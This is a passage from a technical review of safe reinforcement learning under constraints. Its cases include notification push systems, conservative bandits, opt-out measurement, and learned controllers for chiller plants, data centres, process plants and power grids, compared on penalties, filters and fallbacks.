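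Douyin, the Chinese video app with over a billion users, went further. Its earlier system planned each user's notifications a day ahead under a global budget. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, replaced this with a policy that chooses when to consider the next message and then whether to send it. Two hard-coded rules remain, which block messages for some minutes after the last one and after the user opens the app. These rules stop bursts but hardly limit the daily total, since a ten-minute gap would still permit 144 messages a day. The reward does the rest. For each user the policy aims for a high value of

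Σ (r⁺ − λ r⁻)

where r⁺ records activity, r⁻ records harm such as switching off notifications, and λ sets how much the harm counts. Operators can change λ without retraining the policy. Zhang and colleagues credit one part of the training method, which estimates the longer-term value of sending each message, with cutting the share of users who received more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3%. Some users therefore still receive more than 30.

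Facebook's notification system, another of Rawat's cases, limits the average sending rate across users. Its reward includes a penalty for sending, and a controller adjusts the sending threshold to keep the overall rate close to the previous system's. One user may get far more notifications than before if others get fewer.

### A limit on the chance of opting out

In Pacchiano and colleagues' notification example, the reward is the customer's engagement with the app, and the expected cost of each message, which depends on the chance that the customer opts out, must be at most τ. They give a similar example for recommendation, where an item may attract clicks but make the customer less likely to return.

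Suppose τ is 0.2% and the system can send one of these messages:

| Message | Chance of engagement | Chance of opting out |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery update | 10% | 0.05% |
| Friend's post | 20% | 0.15% |
| Flash sale | 50% | 0.60% |

The limit excludes the flash sale, so the system sends the friend's post. If the user has already had five messages today, the friend's post might carry a risk of 0.25%, which would exceed the limit and leave only the delivery update. With a penalty of λ = 50 instead of a limit, the three messages score 0.075, 0.125 and 0.20, and the system sends the flash sale at three times the permitted risk. A λ above about 67 would make the system choose the friend's post, but a more engaging message with the same risk as the flash sale could still score highest, so no fixed penalty can replace a threshold for every message.

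As with the electricity prices, the learner needs a known safe action to start from. This can be the company's current notification strategy, if its opt-out rate is below τ. The algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues then learns which other messages stay within the limit.

A low limit on each message can still allow a high total risk of opt-out. If each message carries a 0.2% risk and a user receives five a day, the user gets 150 messages in 30 days and opts out with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰, or about 26%. At the same message rate, a company that can accept 1% a month would need a threshold of about 0.007% per message. The total depends on both τ and the message cap, so the company should choose them together.

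### Limits relative to the existing system

Most companies that want a learning recommender already have one that works, and their main worry is that the new one will do worse while it experiments. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, imagine a manager who lets a learner handle some of the traffic as long as its losses stay within a set amount. They require, at every round t,

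r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + … + bₜ)

Here rᵢ is the expected reward of the learner's choice in round i, bᵢ is the expected reward of the existing system's choice, and α is the fraction of reward the manager is willing to lose. If the existing system averages 0.10 clicks per round, it would have 100 expected clicks after 1,000 rounds, so with α = 0.1 the learner must have at least 90 by then.

The learner has to meet this condition at every round, but it is still a cumulative limit, because good recommendations can offset later bad ones. After matching the existing system for 1,000 rounds, the learner has 100 expected clicks. It could then show 111 items in a row that nobody would click, since the condition requires only 0.09 × 1,111 expected clicks by that point, which is just under 100. The condition amounts to a per-step limit only in the first round, when there are no earlier clicks to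 offset a bad recommendation.

Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm picks the most promising item and works out the lowest total consistent with the data so far. If that total meets the condition, it shows the item. Otherwise, it shows the existing system's choice. In the example, a new item might earn no clicks, so the algorithm follows the existing system for nine rounds to build up 0.9 clicks, just enough to meet the condition if a new item earns nothing in the tenth. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that following the existing system in this way adds only a fixed amount to the clicks normally lost while learning, however long the system runs.

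That fixed amount can be large in practice. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated an idealised version of a similar algorithm that knew the true totals, and it lost hardly more than a learner with no limit. Most of the extra loss came from pessimistic estimates of the total, and much less from the limit itself. Their improved algorithm relies more on the rewards it has received, and it considers other items that meet the condition before falling back on the existing system. In a test that used real ratings of 40 jokes to simulate new users, it lost less than half as much reward as the earlier algorithm.

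They also argued that a check at every round is often stricter than a company needs, since a manager may look at the results only every few days. They proposed applying the condition only at checkpoints, every T rounds. Between checkpoints, the learner may try an item if it could still meet the condition at the next checkpoint by following the existing system from then on. The table compares three rules over 1,000 rounds, again with a baseline of 0.10 and α = 0.1. The per-round rule requires at least 0.09 expected clicks from each item.

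| Expected clicks per item | Limit on each round | Running total, every round | Running total, at round 1,000 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 throughout | met | met | met |
| 0.10 for 900 rounds, then 0 for 100 | broken | met | met |
| 0 for 100 rounds, then 0.10 for 900 | broken | broken | met |

Checkpoints let the learner experiment early, when it has most to learn. Garcelon and colleagues prove that with a long enough interval between checkpoints, the limit adds nothing to their bound on lost reward. In the joke test, checkpoints were 5% to 12% of the run apart, and losses moved closer to those of a learner with no limit as the interval grew. But the learner has to know something about when the checks will come, because if the manager can check at any moment without warning, the learner must again meet the condition at every round.

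Later work has also made the condition stricter. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) both use the per-round rule in the table, so no surplus carries over from one round to the next. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers systems that learn from users' choices between two items. It keeps a running total that counts only the better item of each pair, so the other item can be arbitrarily poor. It leaves a per-round version to future work.

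A company may not know exactly how well its existing system performs. Suppose it estimates 0.11 clicks for a new item and 0.10 for the existing choice, and each estimate could be off by 0.02 in either direction. If the company assumes the worst case for each separately, the new item earns 0.09 but needs 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108, so it fails. But both estimates may share the same error, perhaps because users were unusually active that week. If both are 0.02 too high, the item earns 0.09 and needs only 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, so it passes easily. For this reason, *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) bounds the difference directly, and in experiments the learner fell back on the existing system much less often.

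All these rules protect whatever the company counts as reward. A learner can keep 90% of the old system's clicks and still lead more users to opt out, so a minimum for clicks can't replace a limit on opt-outs.

### Measuring opt-outs

Clicks are frequent and arrive quickly. Opt-outs are rare, often come late and usually follow many messages. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new policy has raised the share of users who opt out during a test from p₁ = 0.2% to p₂ = 0.3%. It assigns users at random to the old or new policy, and the number it needs in each group is about

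n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size at 80% (the power). The result is about 39,000 users per group, with roughly 78 opting out in the old policy's group and 117 in the new one's. Detecting a rise to 0.25% would take about 141,000 users per group.

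A company can't observe the opt-out risk of a single recommendation. The user either opts out or doesn't, and an opt-out after a message with a 0.1% risk looks the same as one after a message with a 5% risk. A per-item limit on opt-outs therefore applies to the risk a model predicts. The company can check those predictions only across many messages, for example by counting how many users opted out after messages with a predicted risk near 0.2%.

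The 39,000 refers to users rather than messages, because one person's tastes and patience affect their response to every message, so those responses are not independent observations. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026), which covers a daily news email, calculates each user's click rate and then compares the group averages. A small newsletter could do the same for opt-outs, but it may not have 78,000 subscribers to test.

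Large platforms have enough users to detect small changes in opt-outs. Zhang and colleagues ran their test for 14 days and found that 1.9% fewer users switched off notifications than under the old system. They report only relative changes, but if 1% of users normally switched off notifications in 14 days, detecting that difference would take about 4.2 million users per group. Ocejo and colleagues tested each LinkedIn policy on 2% of users for a week and judged it on sessions, notification volume and click-through rate. Those measures do not include opt-outs, and a week would miss many late ones.

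Even with enough users, it is hard to tell which of several messages caused an opt-out. Comparing whole policies, or different caps, on randomly chosen groups of users avoids this problem by measuring the messages' combined effect, but it doesn't show which message to drop.

A falling opt-out rate can also be misleading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are sensitive and opt out at a rate of 10% a week, while the other 900 do so at 0.1%. The overall rate falls from about 1.1% in the first week to 0.5% in the eleventh, not because the policy has changed but because most of the sensitive users have already opted out. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) points out a related bias in historical data, which covers only users who permit notifications and only messages that an earlier policy sent. A model trained on these records may underestimate the risk of a new kind of message.

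### Hard limits or average ones

Exclusions and quiet hours should be hard limits, because a single breach can cause harm or break the law, and the program can check each item before showing it.

Whether opt-outs call for a limit on each message is less clear. An opt-out may lose a user permanently, since the company can no longer send notifications to win that person back. But the company can tolerate some rate of opt-outs across its users, and it can only measure the rate. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends treating breaches of the opt-out limit "as hard constraints rather than tradeoffs". That makes sense as a rule for deciding whether a policy may stay in use, but applying it to each message would mean treating a model's uncertain prediction as a measurement.

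The main argument against an average is that it can hide a group that fares badly. If 90% of users opt out at a rate of 0.1% and the other 10% at 1.1%, the overall rate is exactly 0.2%. The same paper warns that a strategy which increases engagement among heavy users may drive away marginal users. A company should therefore set separate limits for groups such as new users and heavy users, where those groups are large enough. With 20 groups, it would need about 1.6 million users in total, based on the calculation above.

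Message caps have the strongest case for being hard limits, even though a single extra message does little harm. They are easy to enforce, need no prediction, and protect the few users whom an average would overlook. The argument against them is that fixed plans miss good moments, such as when a creator the user follows starts a live broadcast. Douyin's results give this some support, because user activity rose by 0.28% while fewer people switched off notifications. But the new system also had better timing and a better model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the fixed plan. It also doesn't show what would happen if a generous cap of, say, 30 messages a day were added to the new policy. Such a cap would affect only the most heavily notified users, and the platform could measure any drawbacks by applying it to a random half of them.

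## Operational control: buildings, data centres, plants and power networks

Sensors in a cooling system record the temperature at every step, whereas a company cannot observe the opt-out risk of a single message. Breaches of a physical limit are therefore easy to count, but they are harder to prevent because equipment responds slowly. By the time a reading reaches the limit, it may be too late to act.

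### Why physical limits apply at every step

Most limits on temperature, pressure, voltage and flow either protect equipment that a single excess can damage or reflect what the equipment can physically do. An empty battery can't deliver energy, even if its average charge that day was high. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) conclude that most power-system constraints, including equipment ratings, storage capacities and the balance of power at each junction of the network, must hold at every instant. They add that a cumulative limit can be enough for certain lines or voltages where operators may tolerate a brief excess.

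Delay makes these limits hard to keep. Suppose a server room has a limit of 25 °C and a sensor that reports every five minutes, and a change in cooling takes 15 minutes to reach the sensor. At noon the sensor reads 24.0 °C. Without more cooling, the readings will be 24.5 °C at 12:05, 25.0 °C at 12:10 and 25.5 °C at 12:15. Only a command given by noon can prevent the breach at 12:15. A filter that predicts only the next reading would accept every command at noon and at 12:05. At 12:10 it would reject every command, because none could affect the 12:15 reading.

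The prediction therefore has to extend beyond the delay. The state also has to include recent commands, since two rooms at 24.0 °C will behave differently if one received extra cooling ten minutes ago that has not yet reached the sensor. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a polymerisation reactor controller whose designers added past data to the state for this reason.

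Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when a controller doesn't look ahead. They simulated a Brussels house with a heat pump and underfloor heating, where the permitted temperature range narrowed whenever the family was at home. A conventional controller that followed only the current range accumulated 59.1 kelvin-hours of violation per 14-day test (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the range for one hour). About half of that, 29.3 kelvin-hours, fell in the two hours after the range changed, because the controller had not started heating in advance.

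### The chiller-plant study

The most detailed public account of per-step limits on real equipment is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, Google and the building equipment maker Trane. It describes live tests at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each site has a chiller plant, which makes the cold water that cools the indoor air. Refrigeration machines called chillers move heat from this water into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors.

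Hand-written rules normally determine which machines run and at what setpoints, the target values for each machine's own controller. The learned policy replaced these rules. The machines kept their own controllers, and the building's management system still checked each command and could change it.

Every five minutes, the policy read 50 measurements and chose an action with 12 dimensions, such as the water temperature for each chiller, the pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run. The reward was the negative of the energy used. The system had 59 action limits and 24 outcome limits. An action limit might cap a chiller's setpoint, and an outcome limit might require the water at a sensor to stay at or below 45 °F.

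The program chose each action as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action limits.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the most extreme value that each limited sensor would reach in the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design and training data, but different random starting weights.
3. It discarded any combination that failed the test below for at least one outcome limit.
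4. From the rest, it usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of steps it instead explored, favouring combinations that looked promising but uncertain.

For an upper limit u, the test in step 3 is

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is the size of the safety margin, which was 1 in the trials. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and three combinations remain:

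| Combination | Mean predicted peak, μ | Disagreement, σ | μ + σ | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 °F | 0.3 | 44.5 | 410 kW |
| B | 44.6 °F | 0.6 | 45.2 | 390 kW |
| C | 43.5 °F | 0.4 | 43.9 | 430 kW |

B would use the least power, and its mean prediction is within the limit, but the networks' predictions for it differ too much. The program discards B and, if the networks' predictions of power use differ as much for A as for C, picks A. Exploratory actions have to pass the same test.

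The margin is fairly thin. If prediction errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an action exactly at the margin would break the limit about 16% of the time. The true error can also be larger than σ, because ten networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues claim only that the outcome limits hold if the prediction model is correct. Their customers accepted a small amount of violation, but nobody could say how large the penalty for a given violation should be, so the team used a filter instead.

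The 15-minute forecast was too short for some decisions. To avoid wear, a chiller should not switch on or off more than once in two hours, so before stopping one, the controller needs a prediction that the others can meet demand for that long, or 24 steps. The team wrote separate rules for the number of chillers running and used the learned models to choose the remaining settings. It left chiller rotation to the existing system because the effects of those choices last for weeks.

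If no combination passed the filter, or if the plant broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, control reverted to the old rules. A person at Trane then had to flip a switch before the learned policy could resume.

### What the trials measured

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned policy and the old rules in control on alternate days. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. It then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the old rules before the trials began, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant.

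The policy stayed within the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some breaches happened because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet. The result is encouraging for a building, where the practical question is whether the new controller is worse than the old one, but it would not satisfy an operator whose limit allows no exceptions. Breaches that are similarly frequent may still differ in size, so an operator repeating this trial should compare both frequency and size. The comparison should include the two hours after each handover, since changing controllers might itself cause breaches.

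The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to capacity and the policy has few actions to choose from. These conditions also leave the least room to correct a mistake. The trials took place as the seasons changed rather than through a full summer, so they provide less evidence about the days when the limits are hardest to keep.

### Writing the limits down

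The facility managers could tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they could not list all the rules in advance. They had never needed to, because the old controller's rules specified what to do, not everything it must avoid. The managers, Trane and the research team worked out the list of limits in long discussions. Some limits were complicated. For example, one upper limit on a temperature was a nested formula of six other quantities, some measured and others chosen by the manager, who might later change them.

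As with price limits, rules that are each sensible can together leave no permitted action. Suppose each running chiller needs at least 900 gallons of water a minute, each pump can supply at most 1,600, and a pump that has just stopped must rest for half an hour. If two chillers are running and one of the two pumps has just stopped, the plant needs 1,800 gallons a minute and can get only 1,600. The team found conflicts like this when the program returned no action. Handing control to the old controller keeps the plant running but doesn't resolve the conflict, because if no action can meet all the written rules, the old controller is breaking one of them too.

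The team found other faults by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times the old controller had taken an action that the learned policy would also have chosen if the written limits had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed those limits. Checking the old controller's records against the written limits before the trial would probably reveal many such cases. An engineer still needs to judge each one, because the old controller may have been breaking a good limit.

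A limit also depends on the sensor that measures it. At one point the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. With the chiller set to 45 °F, the main sensor therefore read 43 °F. The learned policy set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading up to the 45 °F limit and saved energy.

This works only while the difference between the sensors stays the same. If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor overnight, a setpoint of 47 °F now produces water at 47 °F, and the models need new data before they can adjust. Luo and colleagues recorded a sudden jump of this kind after a recalibration. If the main sensor is the one that is wrong, and it reads 2 °F too low, the plant appears in the records to have kept the limit even though the water was 2 °F too warm.

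The team also found sensors stuck at one value, physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. A limit of 45 set in Fahrenheit would never prevent anything if the sensor reported in Celsius. The team turned its findings at the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

### Models that ignored the action

Before the trials, the team had less than a year of records from the old rules. Those rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings never changed. A network trained on such records can predict energy use accurately from the weather and the load without using the settings. Standard accuracy tests won't reveal the problem, because the settings barely vary in the test data either.

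Such a network is useless for choosing actions, and it also disables the filter. If the predicted temperature doesn't depend on the action, it is the same for all 100,000 combinations, so the filter passes all of them or none.

To detect this fault, the team adapted unit tests from software engineering. For each test, they took one recorded moment, changed a single setting and compared the resulting change in the model's prediction with the change engineers expected. In the records, for example, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (a unit of cooling), but less at 800 tons. A good model should therefore predict a saving when a test switches off one of two chillers at low load, but the early models predicted no change.

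The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and from the records, and combined the tests into one score:

score = average over relationships of ( average of |predicted change − expected change| / scale )

The scale makes relationships with different units comparable, and a lower score is better. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. It covers only relationships the engineers already know, so a model can pass every test and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings.

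Two changes helped the models respond to the settings. The team cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it, even though this increased the average prediction error in some cases. It also stopped training on the old controller's records and used only data collected while the learned policy was running, when the settings varied much more. The old records were about ten times as numerous, but the team could not learn from them, for example, how the number of pumps affected energy use. The trials were too short to measure how much each change contributed.

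This remedy is difficult to use under strict limits, because the model needs varied actions to learn which ones are safe, and they can only come from a plant it is already controlling. The plant produced only about 300 records a day, and the managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. Luo and colleagues could proceed because their customers tolerated small breaches.

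### The data-centre study

Data-centre operators are less tolerant of temperature violations than building operators. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study led by Tsinghua University in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Air-cooling units along the sides of each room blow cold air into the aisles between the servers. Every five minutes, the policy set each unit's fan speed and cold-water valve, a total of 22 settings in the room with 11 units. The air in the cold aisles had to stay at or below 25 °C.

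The rooms' records had the same weakness as the chiller plants' records because the existing controllers rarely varied their settings. Zhan and colleagues trained the policy entirely on 15 to 20 months of past records per room, rather than relying on live exploration, and penalised it for departing from the recorded actions. They also built physical knowledge into the model, including which units affect which sensors. Before giving a policy control, they inspected its recommended actions without carrying them out.

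The temperature limit entered the training only as a penalty in the reward. For each sensor with temperature T and limit ρ, the penalty was proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

The penalty is 0.31 at one degree below the temperature limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above. Because it starts below the limit, it encourages a margin, but it doesn't jump at the limit. A policy could therefore exceed the limit if doing so saved enough fan power. The savings can be large, because a fan at 80% speed uses about half the power it needs at full speed. The reward also adds up the penalties from all the sensors, so cooler air in one aisle can partly offset air above the limit in another. A per-step limit on each sensor would forbid both trade-offs.

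The operator at first let the policy control only four units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. In the first two stages, the conventional controllers on the remaining units could compensate for the policy's mistakes. Between January and December 2024 the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours, and Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limit. In a pair of 14-day runs, the conventional controller also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C, so the record shows that the policy matched it on safety but does not show an improvement.

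To measure efficiency, Zhan and colleagues divided the energy used by the cooling units by the energy used by the servers. This ratio fell by 14% to 21%:

| Units under the policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| None (conventional control, May) | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Four (May) | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Six (September) | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All (October–November) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The best figure, 21%, compares 24 hours in November with a single day in May. Tests just before and after the policy took over in the autumn also showed a clear drop, so the season is unlikely to explain all of it. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves wider, which could have shifted work to the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The ratio doesn't include that equipment, but Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature in the autumn tests.

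To keep the equipment running smoothly, the software averaged each new command with the previous four. A sudden change in the policy's output therefore took 20 minutes to reach full effect, on top of the room's own delay. To stay safe, a system that copies this design needs to include the averaging in its predictions or bypass it in an emergency.

### Methods that overheated the test room

The data centre would not allow less trusted methods in its production rooms, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C to make the task harder and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their own policy stayed within the limit throughout.

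Two of the comparison methods used little energy but controlled temperature poorly. One was CCA, a reinforcement learning method for data-centre cooling designed to be trained in a simulator. No reliable simulator existed for the test room, so Zhan and colleagues trained it on past records. The other was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method for learning from records. It is conservative in that it assigns low values to actions that the records don't contain. This protects against overestimating the reward but doesn't enforce a temperature limit.

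Zhan and colleagues also multiplied the temperature penalty in their own reward by five and by ten. The room stayed below the limit each time, and energy use changed little. This suggests that the penalty's weight needs no fine tuning in that room, but each test lasted only six hours and included no equipment failure. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty may not ensure safety in some special conditions and suggest future work on a method with explicit constraints.

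### Does a hard limit work better than a penalty?

Liebeskind and colleagues tested this in their simulated house, where the controller set the heat pump's power every 15 minutes. They compared penalties of different weights with "hard" versions of the same controllers, which aimed for zero violation. Two controllers used reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG. The third used model predictive control, which optimises a new plan at every step using a model's forecasts and carries out only the first action. The table gives averages for 14-day tests outside summer, with the largest penalty weight from the main comparison.

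| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control, penalty | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, penalty | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, penalty | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Every hard controller still broke the limits. Zero violation was impossible because a test could begin with the house outside the permitted range, and the house had no cooling. The hard learners used a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises during training for as long as violations continue. The violations never stopped, so in every run the weight rose to 100, the maximum the designers had picked. In practice, the "hard" limit had become a large penalty whose size depended on that maximum.

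The last reductions in violation also took the most energy. Going from the largest penalty to the hard version used an extra 0.07 to 0.39 kWh/m² for each kelvin-hour avoided, depending on the algorithm, compared with at most 0.003 between the lighter penalties. That much extra energy isn't worth using for comfort in a house, though it may be for a limit that protects equipment. The designer of such a limit then has to specify what the controller should do in states where no action meets it.

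### Other deployments in buildings

Google's earlier data-centre cooling system often appears in lists of reinforcement learning successes, including the one by Su and colleagues. Rawat does not count it as one unless a public first-hand source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. The doubt has some basis, because Google has also published a predictive controller for data-centre cooling, which Zhan and colleagues used in their comparison.

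The best evidence on the other side comes from Luo and colleagues, some of whom work at DeepMind and Google. They describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. It works much like a predictive controller, forecasting the next 15 minutes for each possible action and picking the best, but they call it reinforcement learning because it repeatedly evaluates its current policy from the results and then improves it. The label makes little difference to the limits, since compliance depends on the forecasts and the margin either way.

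Field comparisons haven't yet shown that reinforcement learning does better than predictive control. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a recent trial in an occupied house in which reinforcement learning cut energy use by 20.9% and predictive control by 18.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Su and colleagues mention that the Canadian telecoms company Telus and the Vector Institute ran pilot tests at small data centres, where a learned controller cut annual electricity use by nearly 12%.

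### Process plants

In chemical plants, the limits cover quantities such as reactor temperature, concentration and product quality. Bloor and colleagues call limits that hold only on average "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". They instead allow a small probability δ, at each step, that any of the plant's limits is breached. An engineer can divide δ among 24 outcome limits, as with the 24 hours of a day.

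Many designs for process plants use a conventional controller to enforce the limits. Bloor and colleagues describe one in which the learned policy sets an economic schedule and a predictive controller carries it out within the constraints. In other designs, the learner only tunes a conventional controller. These arrangements resemble the hotel system, in which the learner chose an average discount and an ordinary optimiser allocated the rooms. The predictive controller still needs an accurate model of the plant, so a layered design moves the prediction problem into a component that engineers know how to check, but doesn't remove it.

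Some learned controllers have run on real combustion equipment. Su and colleagues describe DeepThermal, which operators have used in four large coal-fired power stations in China. Its developers trained it on one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors. In tests lasting 60 to 90 minutes, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52%. Its Lagrangian training method restricted cumulative costs rather than the cost at each step, and such short tests provide little evidence about rare breaches. Siemens Energy and Dubai's electricity and water authority developed another system that tunes gas turbines using reinforcement learning and a detailed simulation, and installed it on four turbines.

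For plant scheduling, much of the research relies on simulations. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, provide nine simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, several of them from process plants and power systems:

| Simulated task | Examples of limits |
|---|---|
| Scheduling batches in a chemical plant | stock of each material, free equipment |
| Blending fuels or chemicals | product quality, tank capacity, no filling and emptying at once |
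| Running compressors that separate air | maintenance before the average time to failure, no output during repairs |
| Switching generators on and off | minimum time on or off, speed of output changes, line capacity |
| Operating batteries on a grid | battery charge, line flow, balance of supply and demand |

Many of these limits are easier to enforce than a temperature limit, because the program can calculate the result before it acts. For example, tomorrow's stock in a tank is today's stock plus inflow minus outflow. The compressor limit is weaker than it seems. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, about 63% of machines fail before the average time to failure, so maintenance just before that point would come too late for most of them.

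Mistakes also have milder consequences in the simulations than in a real plant. When an action breaks a limit, the software often clips it to the nearest permitted value and records a penalty. In the battery task, an imaginary generator supplies any missing power, so the simulated grid never blacks out. A policy trained this way may come to depend on the corrections. Before using it on real equipment, a team would have to install the same corrections there or train the policy without them.

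Warehouse replenishment, another scheduling problem, has gone much further in practice. According to Rawat, by October 2025 a learned policy was ordering stock for more than 100,000 Tmall products held in about 20 main warehouses. Its main requirements are averages: the share of days on which a product is out of stock and the time goods spend in storage. In the reward, one percentage point of out-of-stock days counts as much as about two days of storage time. This trade-off is acceptable because an empty shelf loses sales for a day but doesn't damage the warehouse.

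### Power networks

A power network must keep the voltage at each junction within a narrow band, the flow on each line within its capacity, and supply equal to demand. One common measure of voltage violation, which Su and colleagues quote, adds up

max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0)

over all junctions, where v is the voltage divided by its nominal value. Voltages of 0.97, 1.02 and 1.07 give a total of 0.02, because only the last is outside the 5% band. Like total violation, this measure allows no offsetting, but the study in question enforced it with a Lagrangian method, so Su and colleagues class the result as a soft constraint that the policy may still break.

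A network operator can easily restrict commands such as a generator's output. Predicting the resulting voltages and power flows is harder because they depend nonlinearly on the whole network, which changes whenever a line fails or an operator switches one off. A filter designed before such a change may allow an action that overloads a line afterwards.

Most research on grid control therefore uses simulations, while the deployments that Su and colleagues found are in buildings and individual power stations. They do not distinguish between ordinary and safe reinforcement learning in those deployments, arguing that any method in practical use must avoid constraint violations. The chiller trials are a counterexample, because the policy ran for months on real equipment and broke some of its limits.

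Su and colleagues consider some grid tasks unsuitable for reinforcement learning for now. Protective relays must isolate a fault within milliseconds, wherever it occurs, and no training can cover every possible fault. Other emergency controls must respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds, which may leave too little time for a filter that solves an optimisation problem before each action. For central dispatch, which decides how much each large generator produces, they prefer conventional optimisation because it gives firmer assurance that the constraints hold. They also advise against reinforcement learning where engineers already have an accurate model, or where data are scarce, as in extreme weather. They recommend starting with buildings and small local grids, where a mistake affects fewer people, before moving to regional networks.

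## Keeping the limit during operation and learning

Engineers have four main ways to keep a learned policy within a per-step limit. The table lists them in rough order of strength.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or Lagrange multiplier | at most, a limit on the average cost | training that converges, and operating conditions like those in training |
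| Clipping or masking | every action limit, exactly | a permitted action exists, and nothing changes the action afterwards |
| Safety filter | outcome limits | prediction errors smaller than the safety margin, and an action that meets every limit |
| Fallback controller | outcome limits, even when the policy or filter fails | a takeover early enough for the fallback to succeed |

A company can combine these methods. The chiller plants used exact checks on actions, a filter based on predictions, and the old rules as a fallback.

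### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

A penalty lowers the reward when the cost is too high, so the policy has to break the limit in training before it can learn not to. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tested penalties in four simulated tasks in which a policy must steer a ball or a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. They penalised the policy for coming within a set distance of a wall, and tried six distances in each task. At every distance, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. The best distance differed between tasks, with no clear pattern.

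A well-chosen penalty can do better. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below 0.4 metres. With the right weight, a penalty was about as safe and effective as their own constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they raised the penalties for a drone that had to avoid obstacles, training became unstable.

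A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight automatically. After each round, the algorithm changes the weight ν to

max(ν + c − τ, 0)

usually with a step size in front of c − τ. The weight rises after a cost above the threshold and falls after a cost below it, so low costs cancel high ones. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give an example in which the cost is one unit below the threshold in odd rounds and one unit above it in even rounds. Starting from zero, ν just alternates between 0 and 1, although the policy breaks the limit in 50 of the first 100 rounds. In their own algorithm, low costs do not reduce the weight, and the weight has a minimum that rises by one each round. In the example it would reach 100 after 100 rounds. This puts growing pressure on the policy, but only after the breaches have begun.

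A limit on the average cost can serve as a per-step limit if the cost is the number of breaches. If a cooling system breaks its limit 0.01 times a day on average, the chance of any breach on a given day is at most 1%. Mestres and colleagues use a smoothed version of this count. But the algorithm then has to estimate a very small average from training runs in which breaches are rare, which is difficult.

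### Clipping and masking

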